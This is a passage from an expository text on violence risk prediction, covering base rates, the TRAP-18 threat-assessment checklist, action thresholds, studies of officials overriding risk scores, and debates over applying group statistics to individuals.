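| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.01% | 1,111 | 9,999 | about 90,000 |

In the study of 364 patients, a VRAG score in bin 7 or above had a likelihood ratio of 3.3, and a score in bin 8 or above had a ratio of 4.3. These results would raise a 1% risk to about 3% and 4%, respectively, far below an even chance.

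The same arithmetic applies to a clinician who understands the patient. If the base rate of serious violence is 1%, she can judge it as likely as not only after learning something that is 99 times as common among patients who go on to commit it as among those who do not. The emergency psychiatrist learned that the man who threatened his brother was drunk, out of work and ashamed. These facts explain the threat well, but they may hardly change the odds of serious violence, because many drunk, ashamed, unemployed men make threats and never seriously hurt anyone.

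Allport expected that someone who knew John Brown well would be nearly certain whether he would succeed or fail. When violence is rare, it is easy to be nearly certain that a person is harmless, and this judgment is usually correct, but being nearly certain that he is dangerous requires extraordinary evidence.

Such evidence exists, and it is strong mainly because harmless people hardly ever show it. If every future killer showed some sign but 30% of other patients did too, its likelihood ratio would be only 3.3. A sign that 70% of future killers show could raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to 50% only if no more than 7 in every 100,000 other patients showed it. The gun, the map and the letter together might meet that standard, but nobody has counted how often other patients show all three.

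Several weaker signs can also together provide strong evidence. Likelihood ratios multiply when the signs are independent within each group, so three signs with ratios of 5 each would have a combined ratio of 125. But signs often overlap. A harmless gun enthusiast may own a rifle, practice shooting and post pictures of weapons, and an assessor who counts these as three independent signs will badly overestimate the danger.

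### Threat assessment

Police officers and psychologists look for this sort of evidence when they try to prevent targeted attacks, in which someone picks a victim and plans the violence. Their method is called threat assessment. Allely and Wicks (2022), in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, accept that such attacks are probably too rare to predict, but argue that prevention is still possible. An assessor examines what one person who has raised concern is doing now, who the target might be and what could make matters better or worse. The assessor must then produce a plan for managing the person, whatever the assessment concludes.

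The psychologist Reid Meloy created the TRAP-18, a checklist of this kind for terrorists who act alone. Eight of its 18 items are warning behaviors, which tend to appear close to an attack.

| Warning behavior | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack |
| Fixation | An abnormal preoccupation with a person or cause |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or an agent of change |
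| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the target |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of the intent to attack |
| Last resort | A belief that only violence is left, and that it must happen now |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand |

The other ten items usually develop over a longer time. They include a personal grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, rejection by an extremist group, a failed career and mental disorder. The assessor marks each of the 18 items as present, absent or unknown. A case with only longer-term items should be monitored, but even one warning behavior means it should be actively managed. The TRAP-18 is officially a form of structured professional judgment, with no points to add up. However, the rule for choosing between monitoring and active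 management is fixed, and Allely and Wicks call it "a rudimentary scoring system".

An assessor who waits for a direct threat will miss most attackers. Blue Line's *Preventing single actor extremist attacks* reports that fewer than 20% of targeted attackers threaten the target or the police beforehand. Leakage, or telling other people about the plan, is much more common. In a sample of 111 lone-actor terrorists, at least 77% had told someone of their intent, and at least as many had shown signs of planning. But these figures are all sensitivities, meaning they measure how often attackers show a warning sign. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how many angry people talk about an attack and never carry one out, which can't be learned from a sample of terrorists.

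The studies that compare attackers with other people are weak. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, searched for research published up to the end of 2021 and found 20 studies of six tools, 13 of them on the TRAP-18. In none of them did researchers assess people first and then wait to see who attacked. Across four studies, the correlation between having committed extremist violence and the number of TRAP-18 items present averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. The equivalent figure for the VRAG is about 0.48, so Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues suspected that the TRAP-18's average was too high. The highest correlation came from a study of 44 homeless people with severe mental illness. The checklist separated the violent from the nonviolent perfectly, but only two of the 44 had been violent.

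Researchers in most TRAP-18 studies also relied on public information, such as news stories. Journalists dig up old messages and interview former classmates after an attack, so no such record exists for a man who never attacks anyone. The record is thin even for attackers. Brugh, Desmarais and Simons-Rudolph (2020), in *Application of the TRAP-18 Framework*, rated 77 jihadism-inspired lone actors in the United States and Europe from public sources, and on average could not score half of the items.

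In another study, researchers compared 67 people who had carried out attacks with 44 whose plots the authorities had stopped. The comparison is more informative about which plots succeed than about who forms one. Signs of planning were more common in the foiled group, perhaps because those signs gave the plotters away.

If the TRAP-18's rule had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, which is a generous assumption, 90% of its flags would be right in a study where half the people are attackers. If police used it on people reported to them, and one in 100 of those people would otherwise attack, about 8% of the flags would be right. In a population where one person in 10,000 would attack, the figure would be 0.09%. These figures are the same whether a psychologist or a language model fills in the checklist. Threat assessment therefore depends heavily on relatives, colleagues and teachers to report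 the right people, because their reports raise the proportion of would-be attackers among the people assessed.

### When a risk is high enough to act on

An 8% risk may seem too low to act on, but that depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a person will become violent. Let F be the cost of acting against someone harmless (a false alarm) and M the cost of failing to act against someone who becomes violent (a miss). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the person is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

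p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a needless detention and a missed assault are equally bad, the threshold for detaining someone is a 50% probability of assault. A judge who detains people only when that probability is above 90% is in effect treating a needless detention as nine times as bad as a missed assault.

The formula holds only if acting always prevents the violence. A response that prevents only some of it has a higher threshold, found by multiplying M in the formula by the share prevented. The table uses invented numbers and sets the harm of a missed assault at 100.

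| Response | Cost if needless | Threshold if it always works | Share of assaults prevented | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up phone call | 1 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Home visit, and relatives remove any guns | 3 | 3% | 40% | 7% |
| Six months' detention | 50 | 33% | 100% | 33% |

Given these trade-offs, a patient with a 13% risk should get a home visit but not be detained. The *Tarasoff* judges reasoned similarly about warnings and confinement.

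The thresholds in the table only compare each response with doing nothing. A patient with a 42% risk is above the threshold for detention, but a home visit would still be slightly better for him. Detention prevents the 60% of assaults that a visit would not, but it is 47 points worse than a visit when it is needless, so it is the better choice only when the risk is above 47 ÷ (47 + 60), or 44%. A hospital that cannot make home visits would have reason to detain patients at 33%.

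Very large harms lower the thresholds. If a killing counts as a harm of 1,000 on the same scale, the threshold for detention falls to about 5%, which would mean locking up some 20 people to stop one of them from killing. Many people would reject this however the harms were weighted, because they think a person who has done nothing has a right not to be detained on a 5% chance. The formula doesn't account for such a right. Even under the formula, a flag with a 0.02% chance of being right would be far too weak to justify detaining someone to prevent a killing.

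The TRAP-18's rule is hard to judge by this standard because "active management" covers such different responses. Allely and Wicks list interviews with the person and their family, record checks, social media monitoring, and civil commitment. One warning behavior could easily justify an interview, which may also turn up evidence that raises or lowers the estimated risk, but would rarely justify civil commitment by itself.

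False alarms can do more harm than they first appear to. Szmukler (2013), writing with a sociologist, argues that risk assessment damages patients' trust and reinforces discrimination against people with mental illness. Lost trust can also make later assessments worse. If patients learn that confiding a violent thought leads to a police visit, some will stop confiding, and clinicians will hear fewer of the warnings, called leakage, that threat assessors rely on.

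## Exceptional facts and overriding the score

A formula uses only the facts on its list, and eventually an important fact will turn up that isn't on it. In his 1954 book, Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation that uses facts like a professor's age and academic field to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The equation gives a 90% chance, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would lower the estimate.

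Meehl favored formulas, but he accepted that a person should overrule this one. The broken leg is certain, because a doctor has seen it. Its effect is nearly certain too, since hardly anyone goes out to a film on the night they break a leg. Predicting this requires no theory of the professor's character, because he will stay at home whether he is shy or sociable. Fresh fractures are also so rare that the sociologist's data probably included none, so the equation could not have taken them into account.

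Predictions of violence also have exceptions like the broken leg. Mark, the man who hit a stranger with a bottle, scored +7 on the VRAG, almost entirely because of facts about his past. If a car crash left him paralyzed from the neck down, he would still score +7, which corresponds to a 44% chance of violence in the Ontario table. Any parole board could safely ignore that estimate.

Suppose instead that Mark tells the board he has a baby daughter, has not had a drink for five months and is ashamed of what he did. This differs from a broken leg, though it may feel like one to the people in the room. The board cannot check his shame, and many men who sincerely mean to stay sober start drinking again. To conclude that fatherhood will change Mark, the board needs a theory of how he will respond to it. Shame and fatherhood are also common. Some of the Ontario men with scores like his were presumably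 ashamed and had children, so the 44% already averages over men with and without these characteristics. Mark's news might still lower his risk, but nobody can say by how much without counting how often men in his situation reoffend.

Facts that raise the risk are rarely as decisive as paralysis or a broken leg. Even the patient with the loaded gun, the map and the farewell letter might never have attacked anyone, but a hospital should still act on that evidence whatever his score.

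### Seeing too many broken legs

Agencies that allow overrides hope staff will save them for cases like the paralyzed man, but almost anyone looks exceptional to an assessor who has read their file closely. She can easily build a story around a fact that isn't on the form, such as a devoted mother or an odd stare, and she seldom finds out whether the story was right.

Overrides can do harm even when some of them are excellent. In an invented example, a probation officer overrides a tool's yes-or-no recommendation in 100 cases. In ten, an exceptional fact justifies the override, and she is right every time. The other 90 only seemed exceptional. The tool is right in 70% of ordinary cases like these, so her overrides are right in 27 of them and wrong in 63.

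| | Overrides | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real broken legs | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary cases | 90 | 27 | 63 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 63 |

She has corrected 37 mistakes and made 63 new ones. If she had stopped after the first ten overrides, she would have corrected ten mistakes and made none. Each ordinary override reduces the number of correct decisions by an average of 0.4 (0.7 lost and 0.3 gained), so 25 of them cancel the benefit of ten real broken legs.

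When there are only two options and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. That standard is hard to meet when the tool is usually right, because the clinician has to pick out cases in which it is wrong more often than not.

The share of overrides that must be right changes if one kind of mistake is worse. If a missed assault is four times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold formula from the discussion of false alarms puts the cutoff for detention at a 20% risk. Overrides to detain then need to be right only one time in five, while overrides to release need to be right four times in five. But an agency that weighs the mistakes this way should lower the tool's cutoff for everybody, because leaving the adjustment to individual officers makes a person's freedom depend on which officer reads the file.

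### Overrides by probation officers

The largest study of such decisions comes from the American federal probation system. Officers there use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a 15-item instrument that places people in one of four risk categories. They may move a person to another category with a supervisor's approval. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) tracked whether 259,571 people were rearrested within two years.

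Officers overrode the score for 10.6% of these people, and nearly always raised the risk level. Among the people with overrides, the original categories had an AUC of 0.67 and the officers' revised categories had one of 0.56, not far above chance.

About half of the overrides applied a policy, usually one about people convicted of sex offenses. Officers put 93% of that group in the top category, so the categories barely distinguished among its members. The group's rate of new arrests was 13.6%, compared with 18.9% for everyone in the study. The policy's supporters, however, doubted that a general instrument could predict reoffending by this group, and they may have worried most about new sex crimes, which a count of all arrests hardly measures.

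The other half were discretionary, and these are the better test of whether officers can spot exceptions. The AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers most often raised someone from low risk to the next category, "low/moderate". Of the people moved into that category, almost all from low risk, 7.6% were rearrested within two years. The rate was 7.4% for everyone with a discretionary override who had scored low, and 20.6% for those who had scored low/moderate. The people whom officers judged more dangerous than their scores indicated were rearrested at about the rate their scores predicted.

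The officers' reasons help to explain the result. A quarter of the discretionary overrides cited drug or alcohol problems, and others cited criminal history. The instrument already covers some of these topics, so officers sometimes counted the same fact twice. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, 2022) describes a tool for young offenders that also reserves overrides for exceptional cases. According to CIRICS, a research group in Quebec, staff were more likely to raise a young person's risk level if he had worse ratings for criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes, all of which were already in the score.

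Perhaps the officers were right about the danger, and closer supervision then prevented the crimes. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the original and the revised categories. But that rate could not have changed, because both sets of categories cover the same people. An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, which Cohen and colleagues also describe, gives a better reason for doubt. In that study, people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as other people with the same original risk level. Supervision could explain this only if it cancelled their extra risk almost exactly.

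Researchers have found much the same with other instruments. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), which Canadian prisons and probation services use, adds up 43 items and lets staff change the resulting category. The table gives results that Cohen and colleagues collected for the LS/CMI, its youth version and a youth tool from Ohio.

| Instrument and group | People | Share with an override | Accuracy after overrides |
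|---|---|---|---|
| LS/CMI, general offenses | 24,245 | 15.1% | Lower |
| LS/CMI, sex offenses | 1,905 | 35.1% | Lower |
| LS/CMI, a separate Canadian sample | 3,646 | 6.5% | Lower among people with overrides |
| Youth version, nonsexual offenses | 184 | 41.6% | Lower |
| Youth version, sexual offenses | 204 | 74% | Lower |
| Ohio youth tool | 11,008 | 7% | Slightly lower, not statistically significant |

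Staff who override the score for 74% of a group cannot be responding to rare facts. They disagree with how the instrument scores a whole category of people, and researchers could test whether they are right by adding that category to the formula.

Staff in the separate Canadian sample were unusually lenient, lowering the risk level in 144 cases and raising it in 93, yet accuracy still fell. So nervous officers raising risk levels can't be the only problem.

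Chevalier found that the final ratings in structured professional judgment were as accurate as the summed items, which may be compatible with the worse results for these overrides. Federal officers made discretionary changes for only about 5% of people, so even a clear loss of accuracy in those cases would hardly affect an average over everybody. To check for a similar loss in Chevalier's data, researchers would need to look separately at the people whose final rating differed from the sum, as Cohen and colleagues did for overrides.

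### Bail judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) provides the best evidence that some people can improve on a score. It covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A points formula rated each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and recommended detaining about 16% of them. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the people the formula would have detained, and chose detention or another harsher option for 12% of those it would have released.

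A judge may override a formula simply because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is not a prediction error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how often the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

Some of those low-scoring people were in jail, so the researchers had to deal with selective labels. They relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Many judges already released nearly everyone below that score, so the extrapolation was short.

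About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although that figure is quite uncertain. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the rate of misconduct, an increase of about 15%. Among the people they released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. The rate would have been an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everybody, which would mean that the people the judges jailed were safer than the people they released. The margin of error is large enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but even then the judges' choices about whom to jail did not improve public safety.

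The other 10% of judges did better than the formula. Luck alone does not explain this, because when the researchers divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the others. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

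To see where the skill came from, the researchers followed Goldberg and built formulas to imitate the judges, one for the better judges and one for the worse, using only the facts that the original algorithm used. The two formulas performed almost identically, so both groups were using those facts in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed their formula, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. In lens model terms, the better judges had a positive C, meaning that they tended to be right when they departed from their formula.

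The two groups differed in how they handled information that the formula left out:

- **Facts in the file.** The worse judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They were also readier to release people charged with violence against an adult, or whose file noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim. Those facts did predict misconduct.
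- **News about someone else.** Sometimes the police arrested a defendant who was out on bail for a serious violent crime such as homicide. Over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' rate barely moved.
- **What they said they considered.** In a survey, the better judges put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail. The worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

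These results support discretion for some judges, but they don't show that those judges' skill comes from understanding the defendant. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. In that time, a judge can't get to know John Brown the way Allport wanted. She can notice a mention of mental illness in the report, but a designer could add that information to the formula.

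At a given score, the better judges were also 9.3 percentage points more likely to order conditions concerning drugs or alcohol, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. Some of their success may have come from preventing misconduct rather than from better prediction.

Most of the misconduct in this study was not violent, but Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only arrests for violent crimes. When they tried a more sophisticated formula, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

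A court might want to let only its best judges override the score, but the researchers' estimates are too imprecise to reliably identify individual judges as the best. Teaching every judge which facts to ignore would be easier, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

### What scores do to decisions

If most overrides make predictions worse, giving judges a score may not accomplish much. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when judges received risk scores for sentencing. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges did respond to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. The judges were also explicitly told that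 the scores were meant to lower prison populations, but in a summary for the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), Stevenson reported no net fall in incarceration. The summary also reported racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them.

*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues) reviews 22 studies, covering about 1.4 million people, of what happened after courts and other agencies adopted risk tools. Adopting a tool was associated with 37% lower odds of detention or imprisonment, and the drop was clearest for low-risk people. In places where detention fell, reoffending did not rise.

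Most of the studies compared the years before and after a tool was adopted, when American incarceration was falling anyway. Some places introduced alternatives to detention at the same time. When Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a serious risk of bias, the estimated reduction in the odds was 30%, but no longer statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a 56% reduction to a 10% increase, so the better studies are compatible with a large benefit or none.

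The averages combine very different local results. In Kentucky, a law requiring judges to consider a tool raised releases by 4%, but the effect wore off as judges went back to their old habits. In a randomized experiment in Philadelphia, bail guidelines left the overall use of detention unchanged but led judges to release more of the lower-risk defendants. In one Ohio study, detention rose from 17% to 23% after a tool came into use. In youth courts, tools tended to reduce detention where it had been common, but one court that had rarely used detention began to use it more.

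How an agency presents a score also affects what judges do. Many tools attach a recommendation to the prediction, such as release without money bail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even when the predictions stayed the same.

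Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. A judge who releases someone on her own initiative may take all the blame if he attacks somebody, but one who followed the official recommendation can point to it. Elections seem to affect judges similarly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterward, and misconduct hardly changed. If these judges had been overriding the tool because they knew something about the defendants, they would have had no reason to stop because of an election.

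### Mercy and other aims

Judges often override a score for reasons other than better prediction, and the law allows many of these reasons. A 19-year-old's age may raise his risk score, because young men reoffend more, but the judge may think he deserves a lighter sentence because he is young. If she gives him probation and he reoffends, she may have predicted that he would and thought he should have the chance anyway.

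Stevenson and Doleac think something like this happened in the courts they studied. The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they had aims besides reducing risk. New York's parole board likewise refused parole to many low-risk men, possibly because it thought they deserved more time in prison. A risk tool fails to improve public safety in such places partly because officials use their discretion as the law intends.

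In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, by contrast, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct when setting bail, so mercy was not a permitted reason to override the formula. Some judges may have followed other aims regardless. But the researchers found that most judges did worse than the formula whether defendants were grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, so special sympathy for one group is unlikely to explain the result. The better judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release, so the worse ones were not sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

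Probation officers may override a score for a more practical reason. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, examined LS/CMI assessments of 15,744 people in Quebec. They found that overrides were rare and clustered in a few kinds of case, and concluded that staff override the score when the prediction seems to conflict with how they want to manage the person. For example, an officer might think that a man with a drug problem is unlikely to reoffend but needs weekly appointments, which her agency offers only to people at higher risk. Raising his risk category gets him the appointments but makes the category a less accurate prediction, even if she judged his risk correctly.

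An agency could avoid that problem by recording the risk and the decision separately. The officer would leave the man's risk recorded as low and write down why he should have weekly appointments. The judge would record that the 19-year-old is a high risk and explain why she is giving him probation. If either of them believed the score was wrong, they could say so and name the fact it left out. After a few hundred of these entries, the agency could check how often such facts had actually made the score wrong.

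## Whether a group statistic applies to one person

Of the Ontario men who scored between +14 and +20 on the VRAG, 55% became violent. But a man with that score who applies for parole will either attack someone or not. His lawyer could accept every number in the Ontario study and still object that the 55% describes 74 other men. A larger study would not obviously answer this objection, because it would only describe more other men. Allport made a similar objection about John Brown and his 72%.

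In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) were troubled that instruments built from group data play a part in "life-and-death decisions about individuals". Earlier that year, they had tried to calculate how imprecise such instruments are when applied to one person, and concluded that the instruments are almost useless. Critics of risk tools, including Sonja Starr, adopted the argument.

### Setting the sample size to one

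Hart, Michie and Cooke started with a standard formula for the margin of error around a percentage, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n people became violent, the two ends of the 95% confidence interval are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96. If someone calculated this interval for each of many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

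Suppose 55 of 100 men with the same score became violent. With p = 0.55 and n = 100, the formula gives 0.548 ± 0.096. The rate among all men with that score could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 64%.

The three researchers then kept p at 0.55 and set n to 1, to represent one man. The middle of the interval shifts only slightly, to 0.51, but the margin grows to 0.445, so the interval runs from 7% to 96%. They interpreted this as 95% certainty that the man's own probability of violence lies in that range. They did the same for all nine VRAG bins, and every interval was at least 79 percentage points wide. They concluded that the errors at the individual level were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

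### What the second interval measures

The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) explain in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* why this calculation fails. In Wilson's formula, n is the number of people whose outcomes researchers have observed, and p is the proportion of them who attacked someone. If researchers have observed only one man, he either attacked someone or did not, so p must be 1 or 0, not 0.55.

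With a real sample of one, the formula gives 0–79% if the man stays peaceful and 21–100% if he does not. Even these intervals are unreliable, because the formula depends on an approximation that is inaccurate in tiny samples. If a man's true risk is 20%, the interval includes it only when he stays peaceful, so the interval is correct 80% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

The interval for n = 1 also stays the same no matter how much researchers know. Imrey and Dawid compare a real sample of men, 13% of whom reoffended, with an imaginary sample of 100,000.

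| Number of men | Share who reoffended | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 13% | 8–21% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 12.8–13.2% |
| n set to 1 | 13% | 0–84% |

If researchers followed 100,000 men, they would know the group's rate almost exactly, but setting n to 1 would still give an interval of 0–84%. That interval therefore can't measure the estimate's uncertainty.

Hart, Michie and Cooke illustrated their method with a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns over a diamond. The player's chance of winning is exactly 75%, since three of the four suits win. The method gives an interval of 12–99% for a single deal. They took this to mean that the player cannot be confident of winning any particular deal. That is true, but the player can still be completely confident that the probability of winning is 75%.

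Hanson and Howard made the related point in 2010 that the width of an interval for one person's outcome can't show whether a tool is any good. Violence either happens or doesn't, so an interval that must contain the outcome 95% of the time has to include both zero (no violence) and one (violence) whenever the predicted risk is between 5% and 95%. That would be true even of a tool that gave everyone exactly the right probability.

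A probability can be useful even when the outcome is uncertain. Imrey and Dawid observe that if a man had a 50% chance of attempting murder next week, the authorities would at least consider intervening, even though nobody could say whether he would make the attempt.

Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who developed the VRAG, gave the more practical reply that a court that rejects the instrument must still decide whether to release the man, and will then use a less accurate method, which leads to more victims or more needless detention. They had an obvious interest in the VRAG, and Hart had helped write the SVR-20, a structured professional judgment tool for sexual violence, but the error in the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

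Cooke and Michie tried again with data on 255 offenders and a different formula, one for quantities like weight that vary continuously around an average. The formula includes a term for how far individuals scatter around that average, and that term does not shrink as the sample grows. But an outcome of violence or no violence has no such scatter, so Imrey and Dawid reject the resulting intervals too.

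The intervals Hart and Cooke published in 2013 were correctly calculated, but they were for the average risk of everyone with a given score, not the risk of one person. They were wide because the study had only 90 men, 16 of whom had reoffended or come under investigation again, and a larger sample would have narrowed them.

### Can anyone find a person's own risk?

A person's own risk may differ from the average for people with the same score. Imrey and Dawid call the person's own risk "individual" and the group average that an instrument gives "individualized." They show that ordinary follow-up studies cannot reveal individual risks.

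Two populations could each have a 60% rate of violence. In one, every man has a 60% chance of becoming violent. In the other, 60% of the men are certain to become violent and the rest are certain not to. If researchers pick two men at random from either population and follow them, there is a 36% chance that both become violent, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Following more men would not distinguish the two populations if researchers recorded only one outcome for each man.

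Allport's argument from determinism amounts to saying that John Brown belongs to the second population, where each man's chance is either zero or 100%. Allport may have been right, and no parole study could prove him wrong. But if a parole board cannot tell which men are certain to fail and which are certain to succeed, 60% is its best estimate for each man in either population.

Researchers could distinguish the two populations by observing each person many times. They can estimate one patient's risk of a migraine or a seizure this way, because the patient's own record contains many months with and without one. In one project on violence, researchers interviewed 132 mentally ill people every week and also spoke to others who knew them. A parole board can't estimate a man's risk of killing someone this way, because it can't release him many times and record what happens.

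### Which uncertainty remains

The group's rate is uncertain when the group is small. Hart, Michie and Cooke also complained that the intervals for neighboring VRAG bins overlapped, leaving only three distinct levels of risk. This is a fair criticism of the sample, but Imrey and Dawid reduced the overlap without adding any men. They fitted a smooth curve through all nine bins, assuming that risk rises steadily with the score, and found five distinct levels. The interval for Mark's bin narrowed from 34–54% to 40–51%.

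But the curve also changed some of the estimates. It put the rate for the top bin between 76% and 89%, instead of the 100% observed in Ontario. A judge could therefore hear quite different figures for the same man, depending on how a statistician analyzed the same data. Smoothing is probably wiser than using the observed rate here, because the bin held only nine men.

Imrey and Dawid accept that two instruments may classify the same person differently, and that a court may have no objective reason to prefer either. They also want further checks before anyone uses an instrument in a very different community.

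### One man in two groups

Suppose researchers have followed 100 men with Mark's score of +7. Fifty drink heavily, and 30 of those became violent. Fifty have a steady job, and 15 of those became violent. Mark drinks heavily and has a steady job. The prosecutor can truthfully tell the judge that 60% of men like Mark become violent, and the defense lawyer can truthfully answer that only 30% do.

Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates of violence, so a prediction about one person depends on which group the predictor chooses. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

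The natural solution is to look at men who belong to both groups. Suppose 20 of the 100 men are heavy drinkers with steady jobs. The rates of 60% and 30% don't determine how many of these 20 became violent, which could be any number from none to 15, so researchers have to count them. If they find eight, the rate is 40%, which is a better figure for Mark than either lawyer's. But this estimate is imprecise, since Wilson's formula, correctly applied to the group of 20, gives an interval of 22–61%.

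Each further fact makes the group more like Mark but leaves fewer men in it. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, and the Ontario study had only 618 men. With enough facts, the group contains only Mark, and nobody has observed his future.

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but people can disagree about how many cases make statistics reliable, and two equally narrow groups may have different rates. Narrow groups can also contain too few cases. The VRAG avoids this problem by adding up points and putting men with similar totals in the same bin, even if their histories are very different. This works only if the points are a good guide to which men are alike in risk.

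Two instruments could give Mark risks of 30% and 60% and both be well calibrated, because they group him with different men. Researchers could test whether combining the facts each one uses predicts better, but a judge who has to decide now should probably treat his risk as uncertain between those figures.

### The clinician's unstated groups

A psychiatrist who interviews Mark faces the same problem, although she is thinking only about him. Suppose she concludes that he is unlikely to hurt anyone again because he is ashamed of the assault. His shame supports her prediction only if men who feel ashamed after an assault are less likely to commit another. She is therefore relying on a group, even if she never mentions it and doesn't know how often its members reoffend. A colleague who thinks of Mark mainly as a man who broke probation is relying on a different group.

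Grigson had never examined Thomas Barefoot, so his "100% sure" could only be a claim about every man who fitted the prosecutor's description.

Taking a careful history sometimes lets a psychiatrist estimate Mark's risk from his own past, much as a neurologist uses a patient's record of seizures. If he has been drunk on 200 nights and got into a fight on 40 of them, his past suggests a 20% chance of a fight the next time he gets drunk. But she has to assume that his future nights will resemble his past ones, and few people have committed serious violence often enough for anyone to calculate such a rate.

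Even if the clinician need not ask about other drinkers once she knows that alcohol makes Mark violent, she needs some knowledge of what alcohol does to people to tell a cause from a coincidence in his history. She has usually learned this by studying or treating other people.

Imrey and Dawid point out that if courts needed a precise interval for each person's own risk, they would have to give up every kind of risk assessment, including clinical judgment. The objection does not favor clinicians over formulas.

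### When an accurate figure still seems unfair

Mark could also object to what the VRAG counts against him. Three of his seven points come from his parents' divorce when he was nine. Without them he would be in bin 5, with a risk of 35% instead of 44%. Even if the prediction is accurate, he might reasonably think it unfair to stay in prison longer because of something his parents did. Better statistics would not resolve this complaint, because it is about what the state may hold against him.

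Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in trials. In 1977 L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organizers sue one spectator, using only these numbers as evidence. There is a 50.1% chance that he sneaked in, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet most people think the spectator should win. They would feel differently if a witness had seen him climb the fence, even though witnesses are often wrong.

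Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a particular person must have a suitable causal connection to what that person did. If the spectator climbed the fence, his climbing caused the witness to report it, whereas the attendance figures have no such connection to him. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued that if this spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. They also argued that if those figures were enough to make a spectator liable, he would have less reason to buy a ticket, because it would give him little protection.

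These arguments don't apply directly to predictions, because an assault that hasn't happened can't have caused any evidence. The closest equivalent is evidence of a plan, since a plan can lead a man both to draw a map of his ex-wife's route and to attack her. Mark's parents would have divorced regardless of what he intends now, and he can't change that. His broken probation falls between these, because he chose to break it, but doing so is very different from planning an assault.

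The objection is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Lengthening someone's sentence because of his childhood seems especially unfair, because a criminal sentence is meant to reflect blame for what he did. A home visit involves no blame. A judge deciding on bail has to consider future danger anyway, though a legislature could still forbid her to consider certain facts.

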